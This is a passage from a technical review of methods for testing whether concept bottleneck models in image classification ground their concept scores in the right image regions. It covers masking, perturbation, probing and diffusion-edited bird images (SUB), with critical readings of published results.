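The differences between networks are hard to interpret. A post-hoc CBM scored 46.4% with one convolutional network and 10.7% with one transformer. The transformer's concept scores may be less local, or Grad-CAM++ may work poorly on transformers, and we can't tell which from the maps.

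Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve kinds of CBM in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, using a looser version of the measure in which the box only has to touch the annotated region. On CUB, a joint CBM scored 53.1% with a large version of CLIP and 27.8% with a smaller one. Across five other datasets, three of the models hit only 39–52% of regions that covered less than 1% of the image. Object scale therefore affects the measurement itself. Huang and colleagues avoided this by cropping every bird and resizing it to a standard size, so their results don't cover small or distant birds.

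The clearest evidence against relying on maps comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained the same architecture with and without extra objectives that push the map towards the annotated part. On CUB, two such objectives raised the hit rate from 17.8% to 98.2%, but hardly changed how often the score depended on the annotated part. The researchers tested this by removing that part from the image and, separately, removing an equal area elsewhere on the bird. Removing the annotated part lowered the score more in 66.3% of cases without the extra objectives and in 66.6% with them.

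A map can peak on the breast while the score still depends on the head, because a deep network mixes information from different parts of the image. The features at the position of the breast can also contain information about the head.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman and colleagues measure locality by changing the image. Let $R_j(x)$ be the pixels that show concept $j$ in image $x$. Their most severe measure keeps those pixels fixed and searches for the values of all other pixels that change the score most:

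$$h_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,:\,x' = x \text{ on } R_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

The result is 0 if nothing outside the region can affect the score, and 1 if changes outside it can always move the score from one extreme to the other. The paper calls this "locality leakage", which is different from "leakage" meaning extra information in the scores.

The tests used synthetic images with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The concepts were of the form "the shape on the left is a square". The shapes were independent of one another, so models had no correlation to exploit. The models had three to seven layers and predicted every concept perfectly, yet the worst-case change was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. The change was still larger in deeper models when the models had equal numbers of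 parameters, or when each output could depend on an equally large part of the image. Early stopping, weight decay and training on adversarial images did not bring the worst-case change below about 0.5, and the lowest values came with reduced accuracy.

One objection is that the search produces images no camera would take. Raman and colleagues partly address this by penalizing images that differ greatly from the original, and they still found slightly altered images with a change in score close to 1. But small changes designed to fool a network are also unlike anything in a photograph. A high value therefore shows that pixels outside the region can move the score, but not that they do so in ordinary pictures.

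A gentler measure, which fell as Raman and colleagues added more combinations of concepts to the training data, swaps in another real image from the collection $X$ with the same true value for concept $j$:

$$h_{\text{swap}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' \in X\,:\,c'_j = c_j} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

This test needs no part annotations, but it doesn't isolate the region, because two birds' yellow breasts can differ in shade, or one may be hidden. Since the test takes the largest difference, a single mislabelled photograph can determine the result for a concept, and adding photographs can raise that result but not lower it.

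### Covering the concept

The remaining measure covers part of the image with a plain colour. Let $M_i(x)$ be the image with the region for concept $i$ covered, and let $D_j$ be the concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept $j$. Relevant masking covers the concept's own region, and irrelevant masking covers the others:

$$h_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \big|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad h_{\text{irr}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i \in D_j} \big|g_j(M_i(x)) - g_j(x)\big|.$$

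A local score should have a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking.

On the synthetic shapes, the seven-layer CBM had the highest possible worst-case change, 1.000. Its masking results were 0.500 for the relevant shape and 0.052 for the others. The 0.500 may look like partial dependence, but it is what complete dependence would produce. Suppose the scores start at 0 or 1 equally often, and the model gives a covered shape the score $p$ regardless of what was there. The average change is then

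$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $p$. By the masking test, this model is almost perfectly local, although by the worst-case test it could hardly be less so. Both results can be right, because a model may ignore the other shapes in ordinary use and still be vulnerable to carefully chosen noise.

The tests also rank models differently. A CEM had a worst-case change of 0.724, lower than the plain CBM's, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs. The masking results favour the plain CBM, because the CEM's were 0.380 and 0.355, meaning that covering some other shape affected its score nearly as much as covering the right one.

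For CUB, they blacked out the area around each body part, and for the everyday scenes of COCO, the box around each object.

| Model | CUB, relevant | CUB, irrelevant | COCO, relevant | COCO, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

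The paper describes the gap for the CBM on CUB as 4.7%. The two scores, 0.113 and 0.107, differ by 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, so the 4.7% makes sense only as a relative difference calculated before rounding.

The small size of 0.113 is also weak evidence against locality. The formula averages over all concepts, and on CUB most concepts are absent. If one in ten is present, a perfectly local model that answered "absent" whenever it couldn't see the part would have an average change of only about 0.1. The evidence against locality is that covering an unrelated part had almost the same effect. Covering the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by about 0.10. The probabilistic CBM's tiny changes aren't evidence of locality, since a model that gave every image the same scores would get 0 on both measures. Its results on COCO are better evidence, because masking relevant regions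 there had three times the effect of masking irrelevant ones.

Masked images are also unusual, so a score may change simply because the image contains a black patch. Masking an irrelevant part of the image helps to control for this because it damages the image in a similar way. Raman and colleagues also replaced black with the average colour of the training images and found the same pattern. They then varied the size of the mask over the tail, up to a radius of 30% of the image's width, and confident predictions about the tail still changed little. They suggest that the model uses the colour of the chest instead, and that it may have had to learn to do so because the tail isn't visible in some training photographs.

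A small drop can also occur when either of two features is enough to produce a high score. Suppose the score is high when the model detects either a yellow breast or the black cap that usually accompanies it. Covering only one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough. Masking a region shows whether the score needs that region, given the rest of the picture. Testing whether the breast alone is sufficient would require keeping it visible and covering everything else.

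In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on label-free CBMs. They drew boxes around body parts in a sample of photographs and set the pixels inside to zero. On CUB, the original design's concept scores kept 87% of their value, falling from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, and those of a variant trained with an object detector's boxes kept 90%. Deleting the lesion from photographs of skin disease left the two designs' scores at 81% and 89% of their original values, respectively.

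Jeon and colleagues did not delete an unrelated region for comparison, so even this small drop might partly come from general damage to the image. Raman and colleagues' label-free result suggests it does, because covering the right part had practically the same effect as covering a different one.

### What the scores reveal about the species

If a concept score doesn't depend on the part of the bird it describes, its information must come from elsewhere, and on CUB the obvious candidate is the species. Saralajew and colleagues measured how well the species can be predicted from a finished model's outputs by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on them. They trained one probe on the concept scores, another on the scores thresholded to yes or no, and, for the CEM, a further one on the internal vectors. The table compares the probes' species accuracy with the model's own.

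| Model and training labels | Model itself | From scores | From yes/no answers | From vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With class-level labels, thresholding the concept scores to yes or no removed almost no species information. This is expected because each species has a unique list of yes-or-no labels, so thresholding does not prevent leakage here.

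The instance-level CEM lost much more. Predicting species from its yes-or-no answers gave 38.8% accuracy, close to the 37.5% from the annotators' own marks. Its exact scores contained more information about the species, and its vectors contained even more. A user who inspected only the scores would miss information that adds about 15 percentage points to species accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues also tentatively read the ordinary CBM's 3.6-point gap as a sign of a hidden path. But an ordinary CBM has no hidden vectors, so the gap more likely comes from training the label predictor together with the rest of the model, whereas the probe used finished scores.

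### Limiting what each score can see

Probes measure how much species information the scores contain but not how it got there. To find out, Saralajew and colleagues built models that computed each concept score from a patch of limited size. The model compares every patch $(u,v)$ with a learned vector $p_j$ for the concept and keeps the best match:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_j(u,v),\, p_j\big),$$

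where $z_j(u,v)$ describes the patch for the purposes of concept $j$. They trained these models on class-level concept labels only, without the species task, and then trained a probe to predict the species from the scores. AUC in the table is the probability that the model scores a present example higher than an absent one, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Patch width, in a 224-pixel image | Concept accuracy | AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
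|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed limit (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |

Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence. A square 9 pixels wide is too small to show the shape of a wing or a striped pattern, which partly explains the fall in concept accuracy. At 33 pixels, however, concept accuracy fell by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29, so much of the lost information probably concerned the species and not the named concepts. This separation is inexact because every image of a species had the same concept labels, so some of the lost concept accuracy may have come from recognising the species.

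Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The models with small patches used a different type of network, BagNet, and changing the network may affect more than the field of view.

Saralajew and colleagues concluded that the field of view matters most, while Raman and colleagues found that depth matters even when the field of view stays the same. Raman and colleagues measured how far artificial noise could push a score, whereas Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the scores revealed about the species in ordinary photographs. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

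Training on the species task also adds species information to the concept scores, even with small patches. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model on both concepts and species, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The overall strength of the image features matters as well. In an ordinary CBM, a concept score is

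$$w_j^\top z = \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_j,$$

where $z$ is the shared description of the image and $\theta_j$ is the angle between it and the concept's weight vector $w_j$. A score can rise because the features match the concept better or simply because $\lVert z\rVert$ is larger. In one CBM, the product of the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and images with a larger $\lVert z\rVert$ tended to have more concepts at their maximum. A change in lighting that strengthened the features would therefore raise many positive scores at once. Saralajew and colleagues did not test whether lighting has this effect.

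### The head as a substitute for the rest of the bird

Because each score in the 33-pixel model comes from a single patch, one can look up exactly which patch it was, without estimating it from a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues compared the patch's position with the position of the named part. Their measure is PCK, the percentage of correct keypoints:

$$\text{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d_i < \alpha\big],$$

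where $d_i$ is the distance between the best-matching patch and the annotated part in case $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set $\alpha$ to 0.15. (The main text divides distances by the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but the appendix divides by the image width of 224 pixels, which makes the limit about 34 pixels.) A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image, which gives a rough idea of what random guessing would achieve.

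| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model used the right part of the image for head concepts 80% of the time, but it also tended to use the head for concepts about the body, wings and tail. Class-level labels encourage this because the best patch for predicting "white tail" is the one that most reliably identifies a white-tailed species, which is often the head. Limiting each score to a small patch stops it from combining evidence across the image, but the patch can still be on the wrong body part.

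Instance-level labels reduced the problem but did not solve it. Saralajew and colleagues also took pairs of concepts, such as "white belly" and "white throat", and checked whether the evidence for each concept lay closer to its own body part than to the other concept's. It did 56.9% of the time with instance-level labels and 51.9% of the time with class-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

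These figures cover only cases in which the concept was present, the annotator was fairly sure of it, the part was visible and the model answered correctly. They leave out false alarms, for which the locations may well be less accurate. The researchers centred each picture on the bird using its annotated box, so the results don't show whether the concept score depends on a different part when the bird is small or near the edge of the frame.

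### Blurring a part and comparing the effect

Finding the patch that a concept score depends on works only for models built from patches. To include a CEM in the comparison, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image named by each concept that was present and measured how far that concept's score fell. The average drop was 0.437 for the 33-pixel model and 0.034 for the CEM.

The two models' results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the 33-pixel model is thirteen times as dependent on the right part. Its scores are cosines between −1 and 1, whereas the CEM's are probabilities between 0 and 1. Rescaling wouldn't be enough to make them comparable, because the same change in the logit moves a probability much less near 0 or 1. A drop of 1.7 in the logit takes a probability of 0.70 to 0.30, but one of 0.99 to only 0.95. The two models also used different networks,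 crops and sets of test cases.

Comparisons within a model avoid these problems. For the 33-pixel model, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.355 more than blurring a random area, and by 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part. Blurring the unrelated part still lowered the score by about 0.28, or two-thirds as much as blurring the correct one. For the CEM, the differences were 0.017 and 0.003, and blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by about 0.031, almost as much as blurring the correct one.

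The 33-pixel model's results differed greatly between body parts, which its average does not show. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. This difference fits the positions of the patches.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, although the concept scores hardly moved. This may be because the vectors that the CEM passes to its label predictor can change while the scores stay nearly the same. Someone checking the scores would therefore find almost nothing to explain why the prediction changed.

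The removal test of Yan and colleagues addresses several of these difficulties. They replaced the part with the average colour of the rest of the image and softened the edges of the patch. For comparison, they removed an area of about the same size and shape elsewhere on the same object. They converted probabilities to logits and divided each concept's changes by the usual spread of its logits. They then counted how often removing the part lowered the score more than removing the comparison area did. This should happen about half the time if the part has no special importance.

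For a CEM on CUB, it happened in 67.7% of cases. This is better than the blurring test suggested, but the CEM here used a different image encoder, and logits can reveal changes that probabilities hide. The effect was still modest. On average, the extra drop from removing the right part was 0.64 times the change from removing the other area.

The CEM's results on other datasets ranged from 51.3% on parts of everyday objects to 82.8% on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose classes combine different versions of the same parts. The varied combinations of parts may have helped the CEM on FunnyBirds, as they did with the playing cards, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

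### Choosing a test

For a model that is already trained, the best choice is usually to remove the named part and compare the effect with removing a similar area elsewhere on the object. This needs the positions of the parts, but an auditor can mark them by hand in a few hundred photographs. Several details affect the result:

- Use only images in which the concept is present and visible, because an absent concept has little room to fall.
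- Compare logits, and report both how often the right part matters more and by how much.
- Report each body part separately, since good results for the head can hide bad ones for the tail.
- Repeat the test with another kind of mask, such as a blur in place of a plain colour.
- Cover everything *except* the part in some images, to see whether the part is sufficient.

Saliency maps can help decide beforehand which concepts and regions to test. If part positions are unavailable, swapping in real images with the same concept value can reveal unstable scores, but someone then has to compare the pairs to see what differs. The worst-case search is worth running if somebody might tamper with the images. A model with small patches requires new training and loses some accuracy, so it is more useful for studying where shortcuts come from than for auditing an existing model.

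Concepts that describe the whole object need a different approach. Raman and colleagues point out that every model passes a locality test if the concept's region is the entire image, because nothing lies outside it. Saralajew and colleagues left out overall size, overall shape and main colour when they compared positions. Leaving out size is a serious omission for studying object scale, because a model could easily confuse a large bird with a bird that fills the frame.

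Even when a concept has a clear location, none of these tests can distinguish between two properties of the same region. Covering a bird's brightly lit yellow breast removes both the colour and the brightness, so a detector for either one would pass the test.

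## Changing one visual attribute and leaving the rest alone

Changing an attribute instead of covering it can separate two properties of the same region. If a bird's breast turns from yellow to red while the light stays the same, a score that follows colour should fall and one that follows brightness should not. The altered picture also still looks like a bird, with no grey patch in the middle.

Suppose one picture shows a blue jay and another shows the same bird with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. In a grounded model, the score for "yellow crown" rises, the score for "blue crown" falls, and the scores for the wings, tail and legs stay about the same. A model that identifies the species and then scores the attributes that species usually has gives both pictures the same scores, because the bird is still recognisable as a blue jay. The test needs an altered bird because the two models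 would agree on almost all real blue jays.

CUB's attributes overlap, so changing one may correctly change a few other scores. If a bird's underparts are changed to red, its breast also becomes red, so both scores should rise.

### How SUB makes its images

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, to generate thousands of images of birds with one attribute changed. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tends to draw an ordinary blue jay.

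The researchers therefore generate two images at once from the same noise. One prompt asks for the blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which FLUX draws easily. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove from each image. The method finds the positions where the two predictions are most alike and replaces both with their average, so that the second image steers the first. How many positions the method ties depends on the time $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). It ties all of them until $t$ falls to a chosen value $t_{\max}$, and none after $t = 0.2$. In between, the tied fraction is

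$$\eta(t) = \left(\frac{t - 0.2}{t_{\max} - 0.2}\right)^{10}.$$

For colours, $t_{\max}$ is 0.9. The two images are identical at first, but the tied fraction drops to 21% at $t = 0.8$ and about 3% at $t = 0.7$. After that, each image mostly follows its own prompt. Patterns are harder to change, so the researchers keep those images fully tied until $t = 0.6$. They also name a species that has the pattern in the second prompt, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast. At the end, they discard the second image.

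Most of the results were unusable and had to be filtered out. Bader and colleagues first kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier correctly named all 20 of FLUX's unaltered pictures. They also kept 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5, a model that answers questions about images, recognised in CUB photographs at least 90% of the time. This gave 1,485 pairs of species and attribute. They generated 500 images for each pair, asked InternVL which attribute each image showed, and kept the 50 images it answered correctly with the highest confidence. They dropped pairs with fewer than 50 correct images, leaving 831.

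Four volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute. The researchers removed attributes that were clearly visible in fewer than 90% of these images, along with pairs in which too much else had changed or the species already had the attribute. The final set has 33 species, 32 target attributes and 768 pairs, with 50 images each, or 38,400 in total. (The paper's abstract gives 45 attributes, which is the number of candidates. Grey, white, black and pink crowns are in the final set, but yellow ones are not.)

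### Results for concept bottleneck models

Bader and colleagues measured how often a model detected the new attribute and how often it rejected the removed one. The scores for the new attribute cover the 17 target attributes that are also among the 112 concepts CBMs usually learn. The last column gives concept accuracy on real CUB photographs for the attributes used in SUB.

| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute rejected | Accuracy on CUB |
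|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent CBM, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM, instance-level labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.39% | 100% | 78.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The first two CBMs, which learned from class-level labels, were right about 96% of the time on real photographs, but they missed the new attribute in most of the generated ones, while people found it easily. The human score of 79.4% on CUB is how often a crowdworker's label matched the majority label for the species.

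Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than chance, which they put at 50%. This is less damning than it sounds, because a coin flip gets 50% only by answering "present" half the time, which would be absurd for concepts that most birds lack. A guesser that answers "present" for one image in ten would detect 10% of the new attributes and reject 90% of the removed ones. A detector that always answers "absent" would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on removed ones. The model with a separate network for each concept comes very close to that, so its perfect score for removed attributes is not evidence that it can detect their removal.

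The two measures are more informative together. Let $S^+$ be the share of new attributes detected and $S^-$ the share of removed attributes rejected, and define

$$D = S^+ + S^- - 1.$$

The score is the rate at which a model answers "present" for the new attribute minus the rate for the removed one. A model that guesses at random scores 0 on average if it is equally likely to answer "present" for every concept, whatever that likelihood is. A perfect detector scores 1. A model that recognised every bird's original species and listed that species' attributes would score −1, since it would miss every new attribute and still report every removed one.

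People score 0.91 and the CEM 0.33, so the CEM did respond to the change, even though it detected fewer than half of the new attributes. The independent CBM scores −0.08 and the joint CBM −0.12, so both predicted the removed attribute slightly more often than the one in the picture. With instance-level labels, these scores rise to 0.06 and −0.06. The improvement is easy to miss in the table because those models also detected fewer new attributes, as they predicted "present" less often overall.

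A slightly negative $D$ doesn't prove that a model infers concepts from the species. The removed attributes are the usual ones for their species, so they tend to be common in CUB. A model that guessed concepts by their frequency would report them more often than the new ones, and so have a negative $D$ without recognising any species.

Looking up the original species' attribute list can't explain the results either, because it would put both measures near 0%. Bader and colleagues show a blue jay with a yellow crown that received exactly the blue jay's list, and they suggest that CBMs fall back on the list of the most similar species. That species may not be the original one, since volunteers recognised only 27 of the 33 species more than half the time, and 10 more than 90% of the time. If an altered bird resembles another species that really has the new attribute, lookup could produce the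 right answer. Comparing a model's full set of answers for each SUB image with all 200 lists, as Saralajew and colleagues did for real photographs, could show whether the model is relying on lookup.

### Later models

A year later, in *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) ran SUB on six models, each trained three times. The models included an autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts before it, and two stochastic CBMs, which model the correlations between concepts. They also included MCBM, which Almudévar and colleagues designed so that each part of the representation encodes only its own concept.

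| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute rejected | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28.3% | 61.2% | −0.11 |
| CEM | 32.6% | 52.3% | −0.15 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 33.9% | 50.2% | −0.16 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 30.7% | 51.1% | −0.18 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortized | 33.9% | 52.1% | −0.14 |
| MCBM | 32.9% | 58.9% | −0.08 |

None of the six models did better than guessing. Five of them had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on CUB, while MCBM had only 72%. MCBM's detection rate also had a spread of 18 points across training runs, so its small lead means little.

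The CEM's advantage in the first study is absent from the later one. The two CEMs can't have been trained in quite the same way, because the earlier one had a concept accuracy of 81.3% over all CUB concepts and the later one 96%. The lower figure may be a good sign, because it is close to the 82% that Saralajew and colleagues expect from a model that relies on the photograph and not on the species. But the earlier result describes only one trained model, so it isn't a reason to expect CEMs in general to be better grounded.

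Alshami and colleagues note that models that score higher on one measure often score lower on the other, and consider this consistent with memorised species lists. But the same pattern would appear if some models answered "present" more readily than others.

### Vision-language models

Label-free CBMs and many post-hoc ones depend on models such as CLIP, so Bader and colleagues also tested six of these models. Each model compared an image with every option in a group, such as all the crown colours plus "none", and the option with the highest similarity counted as its answer. Random choice would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time and the removed one equally often. The CBMs judged each concept separately, so their results can't be compared with these.

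The models picked the new attribute in 39.2% (the smaller of two CLIP models) to 46.8% (EVA-CLIP) of images, far above chance. They picked the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, two to three times chance. People doing the same task picked the new attribute 92.4% of the time and the removed one 2.7%. So the models generally favoured the attribute in the picture over the one the species usually has, but the usual attribute still strongly influenced their choices.

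Some vision-language models can interpret these images much more accurately. InternVL answered correctly on every image in SUB because Bader and colleagues discarded the images it got wrong. The low scores apply to models that match a picture with a short text, which is how label-free CBMs use vision-language models.

The weakness also appears with real photographs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CLIP often scored images without a concept higher than images with it, with failure rates of 40–50%. InternVL is less reliable outside the attributes chosen for SUB. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), a newer version matched CUB's labels for 47% of colours, 50% of patterns and 31% of shapes, although some of the mismatches are probably errors in the labels.

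### Could the generated images cause the failures?

A CBM trained on photographs might do badly on SUB because the pictures are artificial. For the human baseline, volunteers looked at three images from each pair and chose the attribute they saw from the full list of options. Their answers indicate that the new attribute is usually visible and the label correct. They don't rule out artificiality as a cause, because people easily ignore odd textures and other traces of a generator, and a neural network may not. The volunteers also had an easier task, since choosing the new crown colour from a list more or less implies that the old one is gone.

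Bader and colleagues have some evidence that a network trained on photographs can recognize at least some generated pictures. Their bird classifier correctly named all 20 unaltered pictures of each of the 33 species. However, they chose those species because the classifier got every picture right, and the classifier was a different network from the CBMs. They don't report the CBMs' concept accuracy on unaltered generated birds, which would be the most direct control. If it were 95%, the changed attribute would probably explain the failure, but if it were 60%, much of the failure would come from the generator.

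Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, came closer to a control. For each SUB image, they checked whether a model scored the new attribute above the species' usual one, which avoids having to set a threshold. They then made the same comparison on real photographs of the species, where the usual attribute should normally score higher. The first of their three models was a joint reader, which is given the whole bird. The second used isolated readers, each given only a crop around one region, such as the head or the wing. The third compared parts of the image with a learned prototype for each attribute.

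| Model | New attribute higher, SUB | Same, real photographs | SUB, head only | SUB, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reader | 44.4% | 15.8% | 32.9% | 52.5% |
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 71.9% |
| Prototype model | 60.1% | 31.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

The prototype model leads in the first column, but it also ranked the wrong attribute higher in nearly a third of real photographs. Eye colour accounts for much of this. The model ranked the new eye colour higher in 77.5% of SUB images and in 65.8% of real ones, so most of its apparent success on eye colour was unrelated to the change. The isolated readers' predictions almost never changed to match a new eye colour, even after Ngo and colleagues added a separate reader for the eye.

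The joint reader's figure may have risen from 15.8% to 44.4% because it partly detected the new attribute, or because the generated images made its scores more random, which would push the figure towards 50%. Randomness can't explain the isolated readers' 71.9% outside the head. They were trained on the same photographs and tested on the same generated images, so those images must contain evidence that a network trained on photographs can use. Part of their advantage may come from receiving each region enlarged.

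Training on instance-level labels also improved the overall figure here, from 55.9% to 62.8% for the isolated readers and from 44.4% to 52.3% for the joint reader. This is consistent with the rise in $D$ for Bader and colleagues' models.

New combinations of parts cause failures even when the training and test pictures come from the same source. Ngo and colleagues trained models on the artificial birds of FunnyBirds and held back 10 of the 50 classes. Every version of every part still appeared in training, and the same program drew all the pictures. A joint CBM identified each kind of part with 94–99% accuracy on familiar classes, but on the new classes its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. The parts were still visible, since isolated readers identified them with at least 98% accuracy.

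In 75% of the joint CBM's mistakes, it predicted the version of a part that had appeared most often in training with one of the bird's other parts, compared with 60% expected from how common the versions were. Hiding the other part reduced the frequency of these mistakes by only about 5.5 percentage points, so inferring one part directly from another seems to explain some of the errors but not most of them.

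Ngo and colleagues used real photographs of traffic signs. They described each sign by its shape, border, background, symbol and text, and held back 49 of 244 combinations from training. A joint CBM recognised the symbol on 98.2% of signs with familiar combinations but only 30.4% of those with new ones. A model given only the centre of the sign did little better on the new combinations, at 38.4%. Rare symbols were a large part of the problem. For symbols with more than 259 training examples, 26% of the centre-only model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 67–77% for rarer symbols. A failure on a new combination can therefore reflect too few examples of the concept as well as reliance on the attributes that usually appear with it.

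Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the generator is the main reason for the poor results on SUB, though its share remains unmeasured. They don't replace the comparison of one bird before and after a single change, which SUB can't provide because it contains only the altered birds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built synCUB, a set of paired bird images that differ in exactly one attribute. They used it to study sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network without concept labels, but the same pairs would suit a CBM. If $x$ and $x'$ are both generated, the difference

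$$\Delta_j = g_j(x') - g_j(x)$$

largely cancels the effect of the artificial style. An auditor can compute it for the new attribute, the removed one and all the others. Bader and colleagues report nothing about the others, so SUB's published results don't show whether a new crown also changes the scores for the wings.

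## Testing lighting, framing and object scale

The difference $\Delta_j$ can also measure the effect of image conditions. When a bird becomes darker, smaller or closer to the edge of the picture, $\Delta_j$ should stay close to zero as long as people can still see the evidence for the concept.

Hardly anyone has made this measurement on a CBM, probably in part because of the data they use. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models published since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, where lighting, framing and object size all change from one photograph to the next. An auditor testing a model's response to one of these conditions will usually have to make the test images.

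### Exposure and the colour of light

The cleanest pair comes from photographing or rendering one scene twice and changing only the lamp. With existing photographs, the auditor has to edit. Pixel values in an ordinary image file aren't proportional to the amount of light, so the edit should start by converting them to values $L_q$ that are, for each colour channel $q$ (red, green and blue). Then

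$$L'_q = 2^{e}\, m_q\, L_q,$$

where $e$ is the change in exposure in stops (one stop doubles or halves the light) and $m_q$ is the strength of that colour in the new light. To test exposure, set every $m_q$ to 1 and vary $e$. To test the colour of the light, raise $m_{\text{red}}$, lower $m_{\text{blue}}$, and choose $e$ so that the average brightness stays the same. Otherwise the test changes two conditions at once.

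Darkening a photograph in software tests a model on dark images, which differ from photographs of dimly lit places. The edit leaves the shadows where they were and adds none of the noise that a camera produces in poor light. Cameras also compensate for dim light, so a photograph taken at dusk can be as bright as one taken at noon, only noisier or more blurred. Testing the effect of dim light therefore requires pairs of real photographs. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, collected 730 pairs in which a smartphone and an older digital camera photographed the same thing from the same angle. A similar procedure would suit a CBM, with one camera photographing each scene at dusk and at noon.

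In their study, they also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of 47 image encoders to detect how strongly software had compressed, sharpened or resized a picture. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate on all three. The auditor should therefore decode, resize and save the unedited picture in the same way as the edited one. Otherwise, a difference in processing may change the score and be mistaken for an effect of the lighting.

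People then need to confirm that the evidence is still there. They should see the picture at the resolution the model receives and answer the concept question itself, choosing from "red", "not red" and "can't tell". Asking whether the wing is visible isn't enough, because at dusk a wing's colour disappears well before its outline does. When the test uses coloured light, they should see the whole picture. A white breast looks orange at sunset, but most people allow for this when they can see the surroundings, and it is reasonable to expect a model to do the same.

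Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had tens of thousands of rendered pictures of people at night in *SynDORBench*, too many to check by hand. They collected human judgements of 2,000, set 400 of those aside for testing, and trained a classifier to predict whether a human could make out the figure in the pictures nobody had judged. Its inputs compared the figure with its surroundings in brightness, hue, saturation and sharpness of outline. An auditor could do the same with a bird's wing, though the outline should matter little when the concept is a colour.

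### Position and cropping

An auditor can test position by cutting windows of equal size from different places in a photograph larger than the model's input. This moves the bird from the centre to a corner without changing its size. The background also changes a little. If that might matter, the auditor can instead cut out the bird, fill the hole, and paste the bird back in several places. Pasting leaves seams, so the baseline should be an image with the bird pasted back in its original position.

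Truncation needs a different comparison, between a crop that cuts off the tail but keeps the wing and a crop of the same size that cuts off the wing. The "red wing" score should hardly change in the first crop. The second has no right answer for a model that can only output "present" or "absent", so those crops should be counted separately. They are still useful because a score that stays high after the wing is cropped out must come from something else.

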